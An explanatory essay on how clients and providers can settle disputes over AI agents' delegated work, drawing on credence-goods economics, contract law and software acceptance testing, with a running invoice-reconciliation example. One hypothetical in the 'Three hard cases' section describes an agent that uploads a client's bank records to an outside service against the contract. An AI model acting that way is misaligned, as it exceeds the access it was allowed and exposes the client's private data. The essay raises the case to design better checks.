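# Dispute resolution for delegated AI work when neither party can judge the result alone

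## Work that neither side can judge alone

Dispute resolution for delegated AI work is the set of contract terms and procedures two parties use to settle whether an AI agent has done the job that one of them is paying for. An AI agent is a program, usually built on a large language model, that carries out a multi-step task on its own, opening files, running other software and returning a result. The client is the person, firm or agent that orders and pays for the work. The provider is the person or firm that supplies the agent and earns the fee if the work passes. Problems can arise when neither party knows enough to tell whether the result is good.

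Firms already pay for AI agents' work by the result. In November 2026 Zendesk, which sells customer-service software, introduced plans that charge companies only for the outcomes they receive. Its chief executive says AI does up to 90% of Zendesk's own customer service (Tutova, 2026, *Zendesk CEO says AI is already doing up to 90% of its customer service*). AIFind's *Zendesk Outcome AI* (2026), a short item in a directory of AI tools, says Zendesk itself evaluates each outcome for quality and completeness. If that is right, Zendesk decides which outcomes its customers must pay for.

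Those are small jobs, many of them worth a dollar or so. In a larger job, a wholesaler might pay 10,000 dollars, or 25 cents an invoice, for an agent to reconcile 40,000 supplier invoices with the payments in its bank records and list the errors. A clerk who spent two minutes on each invoice would need about 1,300 hours, or eight months of full-time work, so the wholesaler is not going to check them all.

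An agent checks 40,000 lines of a client's purchasing records and flags 600 as errors. The client reviews 30 of the 600 and finds that nine are not errors. For example, one supplier always bills an order in two halves, and another gives a 3% discount that the purchasing manager agreed by phone. The provider can run the agent again, but it will probably flag the same nine lines, because no file records the phone call. The client refuses to pay. The provider knows nothing about these suppliers, so it cannot tell whether the client's objection is honest or an excuse not to pay. The client doesn't know whether the agent missed double payments in the other 39,400 lines.

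The client and the provider can use escrow and an evaluator. In escrow, a third party or a program holds the money until the agreed conditions are met; one escrow standard for agent jobs runs on a blockchain. The evaluator is the person, model or program that the contract names to accept or reject the work. It may be an outsider, the client, or the provider itself, as AIFind describes at Zendesk. Escrow stops the client from keeping both the list and the 10,000 dollars, but the evaluator still has to find out about the phone call.

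### Who holds the knowledge

Jobs differ in where the knowledge needed to judge them sits, and there are four possibilities:

- The client can judge. A firm orders a translation, and its own staff read both languages. The provider's main worry is a client who knows the work is good and refuses it anyway.
- Only the provider can judge. A shop without programmers orders a repair to its database. The website loads again, and the shop cannot see whether the repair is sound or will fail next month.
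- Each holds part of the knowledge. This is the invoice job: the client knows its suppliers, and the provider knows what the agent did.
- Nobody can judge yet. An agent predicts which suppliers will go bankrupt next year, and both parties have to wait.

One job can contain all of these. Anyone with a spreadsheet can confirm that a 1,000-dollar invoice was matched to a payment of 970 dollars. Only the client knows about the discount, and checking whether the agent opened every file requires the provider's logs. A disputed credit note may stay unresolved until the supplier replies. It therefore helps to ask who can judge each part of a job before asking who can judge the whole.

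Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), three researchers at Google DeepMind, propose in *Intelligent AI Delegation* that a client should hand over a task only if someone can verify the outcome precisely. If the output is too subjective, costly or complex to verify, the client should keep splitting the task until each piece can be verified by an available check, such as a formal proof or an automated test. This rule works well for the arithmetic in the invoice job. It helps less with the discount, because the files would still contain no record of the purchasing manager's phone call.

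### Credence goods

Economists call a purchase like this a credence good. *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (Darby and Karni, 1973) introduced the term for something whose quality the buyer cannot tell even after using it. The term added a third class to an older classification of goods. *The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2011) illustrates the other two with clothes, which a buyer inspects before paying, and wine, whose quality a buyer learns by drinking it. The usual example of a credence good is a car repair. Even when the car runs again, the owner does not know whether it needed the new part or whether the mechanic fitted one.

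An earlier survey of the theory, *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006), distinguishes three ways a seller can cheat. Undertreatment is providing a cheap service when the customer needed a thorough one, overtreatment is providing an expensive service when a cheap one would have done, and overcharging is providing a cheap service at the price of the expensive one. With the invoices, the provider could undertreat by running a small, cheap model that misses the difficult cases, overtreat by running and billing for five passes over the files when one was enough, or overcharge by billing for five passes and running one. In all three cases, the client receives a list of errors.

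The kind of cheating to expect depends on what the customer can check. Suppose a garage gets paid only if the car works, and the customer cannot see the repair. The garage will then do a small repair when that is enough and charge for a large one. A customer who asks for the old part back can confirm that it was replaced, but the garage is still tempted to replace parts that were fine. Dulleck and Kerschbamer show that the market can keep sellers honest at no extra cost under three conditions: customers are alike; diagnosis and repair are so much cheaper together that the customer stays with one seller; and either the customer can verify which service the seller performed, or the seller is liable when the result falls short.

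The either-or in that result matters for the invoice job. A car owner can tell when the car will not start, but a double payment that the agent missed has no obvious sign, so liability for bad results does little unless someone checks for such errors. The client must then rely on evidence of the work, such as a record that the agent compared every invoice with every payment, or pay for a test of the result.

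There is evidence that the worry is justified in human markets, though the evidence is old and second-hand. Dulleck and Kerschbamer cite a US Department of Transportation survey that estimated more than half of car repairs to be unnecessary. They also cite a Swiss study in which the average person was a third more likely than a doctor, or a member of a doctor's family, to undergo one of seven major operations, though doctors may also be less willing to have surgery. *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (2025) and *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026) have since put AI agents into markets of this kind.

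### Facts that both sides know and neither can prove

The buyer of a credence good lacks a fact that the seller has. In other disputes, both parties know what happened but cannot prove it to a court. Economists call what they know observable but not verifiable. The distinction is important in the literature on incomplete contracts, which Sanford Grossman, Oliver Hart and John Moore developed from the 1980s on. Its starting point is that real contracts are ambiguous and leave out important things.

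Hart's Nobel lecture, *Incomplete Contracts and Control* (2017), uses the example of a power plant that buys coal from the mine next door. Suppose the contract pays the mine more when its costs are higher, and the mine's manager says that a ton costs her 80 dollars to supply. She and the plant both know that the true figure is 60, but no document would prove it to a judge. The invoice job can produce the same deadlock on a smaller scale. Both parties can see that the agent's notes are too muddled for a clerk to use, but neither could prove that to an outsider.

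Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole found a solution in 1999, which Hart describes in his lecture. The contract lets the plant challenge the mine manager's figure of 80 by naming its own, 60. The manager then pays a large fine to a third party and gets an offer for her coal at the midpoint, 70. If her cost is really 60, she gains 10 dollars a ton by selling, so she sells. The sale shows that she overstated her cost, and the plant collects the fine. If her cost is really 80, she would lose 10 dollars a ton, so she declines, and the plant has to pay a fine of its own. A manager who can foresee this gives the true figure at the start.

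In theory this is a complete answer, but Hart, writing eighteen years after the scheme was published, knows of no contract that uses one like it. He concludes that real parties are not as rational as the theory assumes. He also notes work showing that such schemes are fragile when the parties' shared knowledge is slightly imperfect. For the invoice job, the second problem looks worse. The scheme works because both sides know the true cost, and a provider who does not know whether a discount exists cannot sensibly risk a large fine on it.

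### Truth at a price

Sometimes a party can pay to find out the truth. Townsend (1979), in *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification*, studied a deal between two people in which only one learns how a venture turned out, unless someone pays for an audit. The contract specifies in advance which outcomes lead to an audit and how much money changes hands in each case.

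A loan is the simplest example. A firm owes 100 dollars. If it pays the 100, the lender never opens the books. If the firm declares that it cannot, an audit follows and the lender accepts less. Write *y* for the firm's return, *S* for the set of returns that lead to an audit, *g*(*y*) for the payment, *k* for the cost of the audit, which the firm bears, and *C* for the fixed debt. The firm has no reason to cheat if

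- *g*(*y*) = *C* for every *y* outside *S*, and
- *g*(*y*) + *k* < *C* for every *y* in *S*.

The payment must be the same for every unaudited return, because otherwise the firm would always report whichever one carried the smallest payment. In a bad year, the reduced payment plus the audit must cost the firm less than the full debt, or it would never ask for the audit. Townsend shows that, under his assumptions, the best contract of this form requires an audit only when returns are low. Ordinary debt works roughly this way, as does an insurance policy with a deductible, where nobody investigates small losses. He also shows that random audits can leave both parties better off than any fixed rule, which he considers a serious criticism of his own fixed scheme.

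Checking a random sample of the invoice lines will expose a sloppy agent but will usually miss a few rare mistakes, which could still be expensive. A clerk paid 30 dollars an hour takes two minutes to check a line, which costs a dollar. Checking every line would therefore cost 40,000 dollars, four times the fee, while checking 400 random lines would cost 400 dollars. If the agent got 2% of all lines wrong, the chance that the sample contains no mistake is about 3 in 10,000. If it got only 40 lines wrong in the whole job, that chance is 67%.

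Townsend also assumes that an audit, once paid for, always reveals the truth. But a clerk from outside the firm would mark the 3% discount as an underpayment, just as the agent did.

### What changes when an agent does the work

A client who hires a human bookkeeper faces all of these problems too. An agent does more work, faster and more cheaply, but checking may be as slow as before. The agent might finish the invoices in an afternoon, compared with eight months for the clerk. Tomašev and colleagues describe human expertise as a bottleneck in checking, because people become unreliable at spotting errors when they have to follow long records of a machine's reasoning.

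Chiu, Zhang and van der Schaar (2026) write in *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* that agents differ from human workers because they take on many jobs at once, pick up skills quickly and have no minimum wage. In their simulated job market, letting agents hold several jobs at a time concentrated the work among those with the best reputations. The Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that runs from 0 to 1, fell from 0.70 with one type of job to 0.24 with 64 types. When work is concentrated, a popular agent that misreads split invoices may misread them for hundreds of clients in the same week.

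In the same simulation, agents trained more when their pay depended on quality than when they earned flat fees, and the market as a whole did better. This is a reason to tie the 10,000 dollars to the result, but the simulation gives every finished job an exact quality score, which the client in the invoice job doesn't have.

Tomašev and colleagues point out that negotiating, drafting and verifying can cost more than a small task is worth, and that a formal arrangement does not pay below some level of complexity. A price of 10,000 dollars can cover a modest check and perhaps a short outside opinion, but 99 cents can cover little more than an automatic rule.

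Agents also subcontract. The provider's agent might pass the foreign-currency invoices to a second agent, which passes the exchange rates to a third. Tomašev and colleagues warn that small misunderstandings get passed down such chains when each agent simply forwards what it received, and that existing frameworks have no satisfactory way to assign liability. An AI agent is not a legal person, so a client cannot sue it and a professional body cannot strike it off, as they could with a bookkeeper. Any compensation has to come from the provider, an insurer or money set aside beforehand.

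The client is better off in one respect than with a human bookkeeper, because an agent can keep a complete log and the provider can repeat the whole job for a small part of the fee. No bookkeeper would redo eight months of work for that amount.

### Delivered as agreed, or the right thing

When the client rejects the list of 600 errors, it may be questioning whether the provider delivered what the parties agreed, or whether what they agreed was the right thing to ask for. A customer of Dulleck and Kerschbamer's mechanic has similar worries about paying for a part that was never installed or one that the car never needed.

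Suppose the contract requires a list of every invoice whose amount differs from its payment. The 1,000-dollar invoice with the 970-dollar payment then belongs on the list. The provider has delivered, and the client's complaint is about its own instructions. If the contract instead excludes agreed discounts, and the client gave the provider a list of discounts that included this one, listing the invoice is the agent's mistake. Hart's power plant example resembles the first case. The plant needs pure coal, but coal can contain many impurities and "pure" is hard to define in advance, so the contract leaves it undefined. Ten years later, the mine may be within its rights to send coal with a high ash content, which costs the mine less to produce and the plant more to burn.

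In today's agent contracts, it can also be possible to verify that a payment condition was met without knowing whether the work helped. Intercom charges clients 99 cents per outcome for Fin, its AI support agent. If a customer doesn't reply within 24 hours of Fin's last answer, the billing terms count this as an "assumed resolution". There is no charge if Fin's last message was a question, and Intercom removes the charge if the customer later returns to the same conversation for more help. A timestamped log can show whether 24 hours passed, but not whether the customer stopped replying because the answer helped or because they gave up and telephoned.

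In a post on Intercom's forum, *Fin's flawed resolution assumption*, a client (bosbeest, 2025) reported 40 tickets involving Fin in four weeks, 16 of them marked as resolved, and disputed the assumption behind that count. The client acknowledged that Intercom had already changed its billing so that a later reply cancels the charge. This is a single anecdote, and the post does not establish how many of the 16 customers got help. At 99 cents each, the 16 resolutions total 15.84 dollars, far less than it would cost to check them.

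## What makes a rejection falsifiable

If the client in the invoice job says only that the list of 600 errors is not good enough, the provider has nothing to test. The client could instead write: "We drew 100 of the 600 lines by the agreed method. The contract allows ten false alarms and we found 27. We attach the line numbers and the documents." The provider can then open the documents for those 27 lines and count again.

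A rejection is falsifiable if repeating the check could show it to be wrong. The word comes from the philosophy of science, where a claim is falsifiable if some possible observation would contradict it. A falsifiable rejection may well be correct. In the invoice job it would have these parts:

- A criterion fixed before the work starts. At most ten of 100 sampled lines may be false alarms. A line is a false alarm if the list of discounts and billing arrangements that the client handed over at the start explains the difference.
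- A named check. A clerk compares each sampled line with the invoice, the payment and the client's list. A program draws the sample, and its starting number is the first national lottery result after delivery, so neither side can choose the lines.
- The evidence. The client sends the line numbers, the clerk's verdict on each and the documents.
- A result that others can reproduce. Another clerk with the same documents should reach nearly the same count. Two clerks may disagree about a line or two, so a count of 27 is safer ground for a rejection than a count of 11.
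- An outcome that would prove the rejection wrong. If the recount finds ten false alarms or fewer, the client owes the fee.
- A deadline. The client has ten working days to reject, after which many contracts treat the work as accepted.

Under these terms, a client who forgot to list the 3% discount cannot count it as a false alarm. The criterion also covers only the lines the agent flagged, so the client would need a separate criterion for double payments the agent missed.

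### Reasoned, objective and honest rejections

A client can give a reason without giving the provider anything to check. "The agent does not understand how wholesalers buy" is a reason, and it may even be true, but no recount would settle it. (In the blockchain escrow standard for agent jobs, even a reason is optional.)

An objective complaint, one that doesn't depend on taste, can still be unfalsifiable. If a client reports that the agent's spreadsheet crashed the client's accounting software, but kept no log and has since replaced the software, nobody can repeat the test. A complaint can also be objective but unrelated to the contract, for example that the agent sorted a list by date when the client would have preferred it sorted by supplier.

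Whether a rejection is honest is a separate question from whether it is justified. Open Casebook's *Breach*, a chapter of an online law textbook, reproduces an illustration from the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, an influential summary of US contract law. A contractor repairs a building for 20,000 dollars, payable when the owner's architect is satisfied. The architect is not satisfied and explains why, but other experts think the work is fine and disagree with the explanation. The contractor gets nothing because the architect's dissatisfaction is honest, even if it is unreasonable. Conversely, a client who is short of cash may look for an excuse not to pay and find a real defect. If a rejection is falsifiable, the provider doesn't have to prove anything about the client's motives.

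A rejection can also seem petty even when every recount confirms it. In a contract appeal involving the U.S. Government Printing Office, a printer of bumper stickers for Marine recruitment admitted that some stickers did not exactly meet the specifications. It argued that the errors were too small to justify rejecting the whole lot, since no prospective recruit would examine a sticker under a microscope. Measuring the stickers again would not settle that dispute. The parties needed a tolerance in the contract, like the ten false alarms allowed in the invoice job.

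### The argument for requiring one

The case for writing falsifiable rejection into a contract has three premises and a conclusion:

1. If nobody can show a rejection to be wrong, a client can refuse good work without risk.
2. Providers foresee this, so they raise their prices, ask for payment in advance or turn the work down.
3. Fixing a check in the contract often costs less than that.
4. The contract should therefore require the client to make any rejection falsifiable.

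A client who refuses good work takes some risk, because it may lose a provider it wants to use again, and the provider may sue. But a lawsuit over 10,000 dollars can easily cost more than it recovers, and Open Casebook's chapter begins with the remark that "Self-help is typically vastly cheaper than a lawsuit." Refusal is also more tempting with an agent's work than with a builder's. An owner who rejects a factory wall has to take it down and buy another, while the client who rejects the list of 600 errors can still use it to reclaim double payments.

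The support for the second premise is thin. The US appeals judge Posner (1983) reasoned this way in *Morin Building Products Company, Inc. v. Baystone Construction, Inc.*, a case about a General Motors factory. Morin, a subcontractor, had put up walls of unpainted "mill finish" aluminum, which usually looks uneven. General Motors rejected the walls because the finish looked uneven from a sharp angle in bright sunlight, and Baystone, the main contractor, withheld the last $23,000. Posner thought that a builder who promised whatever perfection the owner's agent insisted on would run a considerable risk of rejection and could be expected to ask for a higher price. He calls his account of the parties' intentions conjecture, and he gives no figures on prices. An AI provider may also lose less from a rejection than Morin did, because running an agent costs a smaller share of the fee than building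 aluminum walls does. A provider could instead ask for payment in advance, but the client would then bear the risk of bad work.

Whether a check is worth its cost depends on the size of the job. Let *F* be the fee a provider needs on average and *q* the share of good jobs that clients wrongly refuse to pay for. To average *F*, the provider must charge *F*/(1 − *q*), a surcharge of *Fq*/(1 − *q*). If *F* is 10,000 dollars and clients refuse one good job in ten, the surcharge is 1,111 dollars. Suppose agreeing on the criterion costs 500 dollars in staff time and having a clerk check 100 lines costs another 100 dollars. The check then costs less than the surcharge if clients would wrongly refuse more than about 6% of good jobs. At the same one-in-ten refusal rate, the surcharge on a 99-cent job is 11 cents, which pays for 13 seconds of the clerk's time. A provider of such jobs needs an automatic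 check, or a criterion it can write once and use thousands of times.

The calculation favors the check because it assumes that including one in the contract prevents all wrongful refusals. Even so, the conclusion holds for jobs like the invoices, where a modest check protects a large fee. Honest clients gain the most from offering a check, because without one the provider cannot tell them from dishonest clients and has to charge everyone the surcharge.

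A rejection can be falsifiable even if its criterion is unfair. For example, a client could demand zero false alarms in 600 lines and reject the work after finding one. The provider can protect itself by reading the criterion before signing.

### Work that the criteria leave out

Suppose the client also wants notes that a clerk can follow, but no criterion covers them. The provider is paid for accurate lines, so it uses its computing budget on accuracy and hands over muddled notes. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) formalizes this problem, which is the main objection to paying by fixed criteria. One of its examples is the proposal to pay teachers by their pupils' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would drop curiosity, creative thinking and writing in favor of the basic skills on the test. In 1989, a teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, was caught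 after giving pupils the answers to a statewide test to improve her own performance rating.

In their model, a worker divides effort among several tasks. A simple version has two, with effort *t*₁ on accuracy and *t*₂ on the notes. The employer pays *αx* + *β*, where *x* is a measured result, *α* is the bonus per unit and *β* is a fixed sum. If *x* depends only on accuracy, and the cost *C* only on total effort, the worker picks the efforts that maximize

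*αμ*(*t*₁) − *C*(*t*₁ + *t*₂),

where *μ*(*t*₁) is the measured result to expect from effort *t*₁. Moving an hour from the notes to accuracy raises the worker's pay and costs nothing extra, however much the employer values the notes. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that a fixed wage can then be the best contract, even if the employer has a good measure of some of the work. More generally, the harder it is to measure one task, the weaker the bonus should be for any other task that competes with it for the worker's attention.

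A fixed fee, paid whatever the worker delivers, works only if the worker does a decent job without a bonus. A teacher may do so out of concern for the pupils. A provider that pays for every minute of computing saves money by using less of it, and perhaps only the hope of repeat business discourages it from doing so. A fixed fee is therefore a doubtful remedy for the invoice job.

A more promising reply is to tie part of the fee to criteria and leave the rest to the client's judgment. The client might owe 7,000 dollars if the list passes the check, and another 3,000 if it is honestly satisfied with the notes. A dishonest client can then withhold at most 3,000, and a provider that neglects the notes risks losing the same amount. But if a client always withholds the 3,000, the provider will learn to ignore the notes. The only obvious way to find the right split is to try one and adjust it in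 the next contract.

The client could also split the work between two providers. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, an employer does best to give the easily measured tasks to one worker, with strong incentives, and the remaining tasks to another. The client could order the list from one provider under a strict criterion and pay a second a fixed fee to write the notes. But the second provider would need the first agent's records, so bad notes might be either provider's fault.

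### Duties to name the defect

Commercial law has long required buyers to be specific when they reject something. The West Virginia Legislature's *Waiver of buyer's objections by failure to particularize* is that state's version of section 2-605 of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model law that US states enact with some changes. The section applies when a buyer rejects goods without naming a defect that a reasonable inspection would have revealed. If the seller could have fixed the defect after timely notice, the buyer can no longer use it to justify the rejection or prove a breach of contract. Between merchants, the same penalty applies if the seller asked in writing, after the rejection, for a full and final list of defects and the buyer left this one out.

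International sales have a stricter rule. Under Article 39 of the United Nations (1980) convention on contracts for the international sale of goods, a buyer must notify the seller of the nature of a defect within a reasonable time after the buyer discovered it or should have discovered it, and normally within two years of delivery. A buyer who does not give notice loses the right to rely on the defect, which usually means paying the full price with no claim for repair or damages. The seller cannot rely on this rule if it knew of the defect and did not disclose it, and a buyer with a reasonable excuse for not giving notice may still claim a lower price or damages other than lost profit.

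Courts have had to decide how specific a buyer's notice of defects must be, and the UN's trade law commission collected their decisions in a digest (UNCITRAL, 2016). "Poor quality" was too vague, and so was a notice that frozen bacon was rancid, because the buyer had not indicated whether all of it was. A buyer of frozen peppers did better by reporting that the slices were yellow and glassy, that 36% were broken and that they were under 3 cm long. A buyer can describe the symptoms without giving their cause, but they have to be the right symptoms. One buyer complained that its truffles had softened, when they actually had worms. The court found this notice insufficient, even though most professional sellers would have understood that soft truffles have worms.

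That decision seems too strict, and other courts in the digest warn against demanding so much detail. One court thought that a seller who is unsure what a complaint means can be expected to ask. Courts also disagree about what a reasonable time is. Some start from eight days after delivery, while others allow a month after the buyer discovered the defect or should have discovered it. Firms can avoid most of that argument by writing a fixed period, such as "ten working days", into their contract.

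Banks work under the strictest version of the duty. In a letter of credit, a buyer's bank promises to pay the seller once the seller presents certain documents, such as an invoice and a shipping record. The usual rules are the International Chamber of Commerce (ICC)'s *Uniform Customs and Practice for Documentary Credits* (2007), known as UCP 600. Article 14 gives the bank at most five banking days to decide, from the documents alone, whether they appear to comply. An earlier version allowed a reasonable time of up to seven, according to the ICC's *Examination of Documents Waiver of Discrepancies and Notice*. The bank may ask the buyer to waive a discrepancy, but it gets no extra time for that. Under Article 16, a bank that refuses must send a single notice by the end of the fifth banking day, stating that it refuses, every discrepancy it relies on and what it is doing with the documents.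 A bank that fails to follow the article can no longer claim that the documents do not comply.

These rules come close to requiring a falsifiable rejection, because anyone with the letter of credit and the documents can repeat the bank's comparison. Sales law requires less, since a buyer must name the defect but not a check for it. The banking rules are clear, but under them banks deal only with documents and never look at the goods. Under Article 14, banks must also disregard any condition for which the letter of credit names no document as proof. An agent contract could borrow this rule, so that a criterion without a named check does not count.

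Strict notice rules can themselves cause disputes. *Serving notice under art 16(c)(iii) of UCP 600*, in Lloyd's Shipping & Trade Law, discusses Fortis Bank v Indian Overseas Bank, a 2010 English case. The court held that a bank must handle the documents as it promised in its notice, or lose its objections. The article calls this penalty draconian. In an ICC case, a bank asked for a claim to be withdrawn because the buyer's side had already paid about $37.7 million under the same invoice. Instead of addressing the payment, the other bank replied that the refusal was invalid because it contained no express refusal and did not explain what would happen to the documents. An agent contract should penalize a rejection more heavily for failing to identify a defect than for omitting a formality.

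Sales law may not apply to AI agents' work. Section 2-605 is in the sales part of the Uniform Commercial Code, and the UN convention excludes contracts in which the seller mainly supplies labor or other services. Checking 40,000 invoices looks like a service. UCP 600 applies only to a letter of credit whose text adopts it. General US contract law offers some help. Under a Restatement rule that is not limited to goods, a party that gives inadequate reasons for a rejection can lose the right to rely on an unmet condition. But a client and a provider who want a duty to name defects would be safer writing it into their contract.

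### Work that must satisfy the client

Many contracts have no criterion beyond the client's satisfaction, but they can still be binding. The California Supreme Court held that a land purchase contract was valid even though it depended on the buyer obtaining "satisfactory" leases.

Section 228 of the Restatement, which Posner quotes, favors an objective test of a client's dissatisfaction if it is practicable to decide whether a reasonable person in the client's position would be satisfied. Otherwise a court will uphold the rejection as long as the client is honestly dissatisfied. In Posner's examples, a steel plant cannot reject pig iron because its manager dislikes the shape of the pigs, but someone who commissions a portrait and reserves the right to reject it can do so on taste alone, because he wants a picture that pleases him rather than connoisseurs.

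Posner considered the factory wall more like the pig iron. The contract made the owner's decisions on "artistic effect" final, but the phrase came from a standard form, and factories are not usually meant to be beautiful. There was also evidence that the replacement walls, which General Motors accepted, had the same stripes. Morin won its $23,000. Posner added that an unreasonable rejection would have been valid if the parties had really meant payment to depend on the private taste of General Motors' representative.

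Under a reasonable-person test, the provider can show that a rejection was wrong, but only at trial and by a standard that nobody can apply with confidence beforehand. The contract for the wall required the new siding to match the old. It could have included an approved sample and a distance from which to compare the two. Posner suggested more simply that an owner who wanted a uniform finish could have ordered painted siding.

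The grounds for challenging a rejection change when an outside evaluator judges the work. In the Restatement's illustration, the contractor does not get paid if the architect is honestly dissatisfied, but does if the architect admits to being satisfied and still withholds the certificate. The contractor also gets paid if the architect ought reasonably to have been satisfied and either made no proper inspection and gave no reasons, or got the facts badly wrong. A provider could use the same argument against an AI evaluator that never opened the files. It is less clear how a court would treat an "honest" judgment by a language model, so a record of which files the model opened would be more useful.

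### Three hard cases

A client orders a logo from an agent and rejects it as dull. No count or measurement can test that judgment. The contract can specify the file format and colors and require the name to be legible at thumbnail size, but a logo that meets all these requirements may still be dull. The contract could also have 20 of the client's customers compare the old logo with the new one, and require at least 12 to prefer the new one. A rejection based on that vote is falsifiable, but the client may not share the customers' preference. If the client's own taste is what matters, it is better to say so in the contract and agree on a smaller fee for a logo the client turns down, so that the provider knows what it is risking.

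A complaint that a research report "misses the point" is easier to test. Suppose a firm asks an agent whether it should open a clinic in Poland and gets 40 pages on the size of the market. If the contract listed the questions to answer, the client can name one that the report leaves out, such as whether a foreign firm can get a license. The provider can disprove this by pointing to the page that answers it. Judging whether the answer is good takes an expert, and experts may disagree. If the contract did not list the license question, the agent delivered what the client ordered, and the client should pay and ask for another report.

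The last case is a correct answer reached by forbidden means. The contract for the invoice job prohibits sending bank records to outside services, but the agent uploads some of them to a translation website and returns a perfect list. Checking the list cannot reveal the upload, so the criterion has to cover the agent's conduct and the check has to use the agent's log of outside connections. If the client names an upload and the time it happened, the provider can disprove the charge by showing that the destination address belonged to the client's own server. If the provider can edit the log, a missing entry is only weak evidence that no upload took place, because the provider could have deleted it.

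A proven breach of this kind does not necessarily cost the provider the whole fee. In an example from the Restatement, a builder promises to use only pipe made by Reading. Without the builder's knowledge, a subcontractor installs Cohoes pipe, which is identical except for the name stamped on it, and the owner withholds the last 10,000 dollars of a 75,000-dollar price. A court may let the builder recover the money, minus any damages, because losing it all would be out of proportion to the harm. Keeping bank records private, unlike using a particular brand of pipe, has a value of its own. A contract can remove some of the doubt by stating in advance which breaches forfeit the fee and which only reduce it.

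### Acceptance needs a record too

A wrong acceptance is harder to spot than a wrong rejection because nobody complains at the time. The provider has been paid, and the client believes the work is good. An evaluator that passes everything would please providers and, for a while, clients. The risk is greatest when the provider is also the evaluator, as Zendesk reportedly is for its own outcomes.

An acceptance should therefore contain the same parts as a rejection. For the invoice job, the evaluator would record that it sampled 100 lines by the agreed method, found four false alarms (the contract allows ten), and kept the documents. A client who later suspects that the evaluator never checked the lines can repeat the count.

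The record should also list what the evaluator did not check, because the client can lose later claims by accepting the work. Under section 2-605, a buyer who pays against documents without reserving its rights cannot recover the payment for defects apparent in those documents. UNCITRAL's digest describes a buyer who negotiated a lower price for video recorders because of certain defects and so lost the right to object to others it already knew about. Hidden defects are treated more leniently, but a buyer who neglects to look cannot count on this. According to the CISG Advisory Council, a group of scholars who interpret the UN convention, the time for giving notice starts when an examination would have revealed the defect, but there is no separate penalty for failing to examine the goods. A client who samples only the flagged lines should state in its acceptance that it has not tested for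 missed double payments, and the contract should set a deadline for that test.

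## Acceptance tests in software contracts and in contracts for AI agents

An acceptance test is a check, set out in the contract, that work must pass before the client has to pay for it. Large software contracts describe these tests step by step, and many of the steps would also suit an AI agent's work.

The UK government's *Schedule 14 (Testing Procedures)* (2023) is a detailed example. It is part of a template for complex, high-risk services worth more than £20 million, according to the template's official page, the Cabinet Office's *Model Services Contract* (2023). The government has since revised the template, but the Department for Work and Pensions used this version of the schedule in a contract dated May 2025. A 10,000-dollar invoice job is too small to justify that much paperwork, though most of the steps have a cheap equivalent.

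### From test plan to payment

The supplier writes a test plan and sends it to the client at least 20 working days before testing starts. The plan lists each test, what counts as passing it and how a retest would work. The client may not unreasonably withhold approval. The supplier then writes a specification with the test scripts, the expected results, the test data and a description of how closely that data resembles live data. In the invoice job, the parties can test the delivered list itself, so they don't need separate test data unless the client wants to try the agent on a few hundred old invoices first.

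The supplier runs the tests, and the client can send witnesses. Witnesses take no part in running the tests, but they can record defects, write an independent report and ask the supplier to demonstrate a repair. In the invoice job the roles are reversed, because the client's clerk does the checking. The contract should therefore let the provider watch, or at least see the clerk's verdict on every line.

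The supplier delivers a report within five working days of the end of testing. The report lists which criteria the system met, which it failed and which nobody tested, and specifies the hardware and software involved. For an agent, the software details should include the model version and the instructions it ran on.

Schedule 14 sorts defects into five levels of severity. A level 1 defect does damage that the system cannot recover from, such as losing data. A level 2 defect stops something from working properly and has no practicable workaround. Level 3 covers similar faults that have a workaround, level 4 covers wrong behavior with a simple workaround, and level 5 covers minor problems that need no workaround. A single defect at level 1 or 2 blocks payment. For the other levels, the test plan sets a maximum number of defects. If the system stays within the maximum, the client must normally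 issue the certificate that entitles the supplier to payment. If the system exceeds it but has no level 1 or 2 defects, the client can issue a conditional certificate, and the supplier makes repairs under an agreed plan.

The same scheme works for the invoices. One upload of bank records to an outside service would fail the whole job, while a wrongly judged line would count toward a maximum. But Schedule 14 also lets the client treat the maximum as exceeded if it regards the combined effect of the minor defects as equally bad. An agent contract should not copy this loophole, because a recount could not show the client's opinion to be wrong.

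### Who decides how bad a defect is

Under Schedule 14, the client and the supplier have to agree on the severity of each defect, and a fast-track dispute procedure applies if they can't. They may well disagree, because moving one defect from level 2 to level 3 may determine whether the supplier gets paid.

A well-documented dispute of this kind concerned Horizon, the accounting system that ICL Pathway built for British post offices. Baines (1999), writing for the Post Office in August, listed four disputed defects that the Post Office considered highly severe. In one, counter computers locked up and staff had to restart them. In another, two versions of the cash account did not match. ICL Pathway rated the lockups "low" and the Post Office rated them "high", according to a draft in the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry's *Acceptance Incident Numbers 298 and 376*. ICL Pathway rated the mismatched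 accounts "medium", and its *Acceptance Incident 376* (1999) proposed that the Post Office lower its rating to match.

Running the tests again would not have settled the argument over how seriously to rate the defects. Minutes published by the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2025) record that both sides agreed to rate each defect by its effect on the business once every post office was using the system. They also agreed to fit all stages of the dispute procedure, except arbitration, into one day.

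Horizon went into use across the country, and prosecutors later used its faulty figures to wrongly convict hundreds of postmasters. The ratings alone don't explain those convictions, but "medium" is hard to defend now as a rating for accounts that did not match. In the invoice job, the parties could define a serious error by a dollar amount instead of an adjective, for example as a missed double payment of more than 5,000 dollars.

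### The client that never sent a report

The Disclosure and Barring Service (DBS), which runs criminal record checks in England and Wales, hired Tata Consultancy Services in 2012 to replace its paper-based processes with a digital system. The project went badly, and Tata sued for about £125 million. DBS at one point valued its counterclaim at over £100 million. After a trial that took a full court term, DBS had to pay just under £5 million.

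One issue, DBS's claim for £1.592 million in delay payments, went to appeal. Under the contract, if work failed its acceptance test or missed a milestone because of Tata's default, DBS "shall promptly issue" a report describing what was wrong. DBS would "then" have three options, one of which was to demand delay payments. DBS had issued no reports. It argued that a report would have been useless because Tata already knew it was late.

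Lord Justice Coulson (2025), in *Disclosure and Barring Service v Tata Consultancy Services Limited*, rejected that argument, and DBS lost the money. The report had to either classify the test failures or describe the defects in detail, and also give any other reasons for the delay, which only DBS might know. The other two options, a conditional certificate and a formal dispute, could not work until someone had listed the defects.

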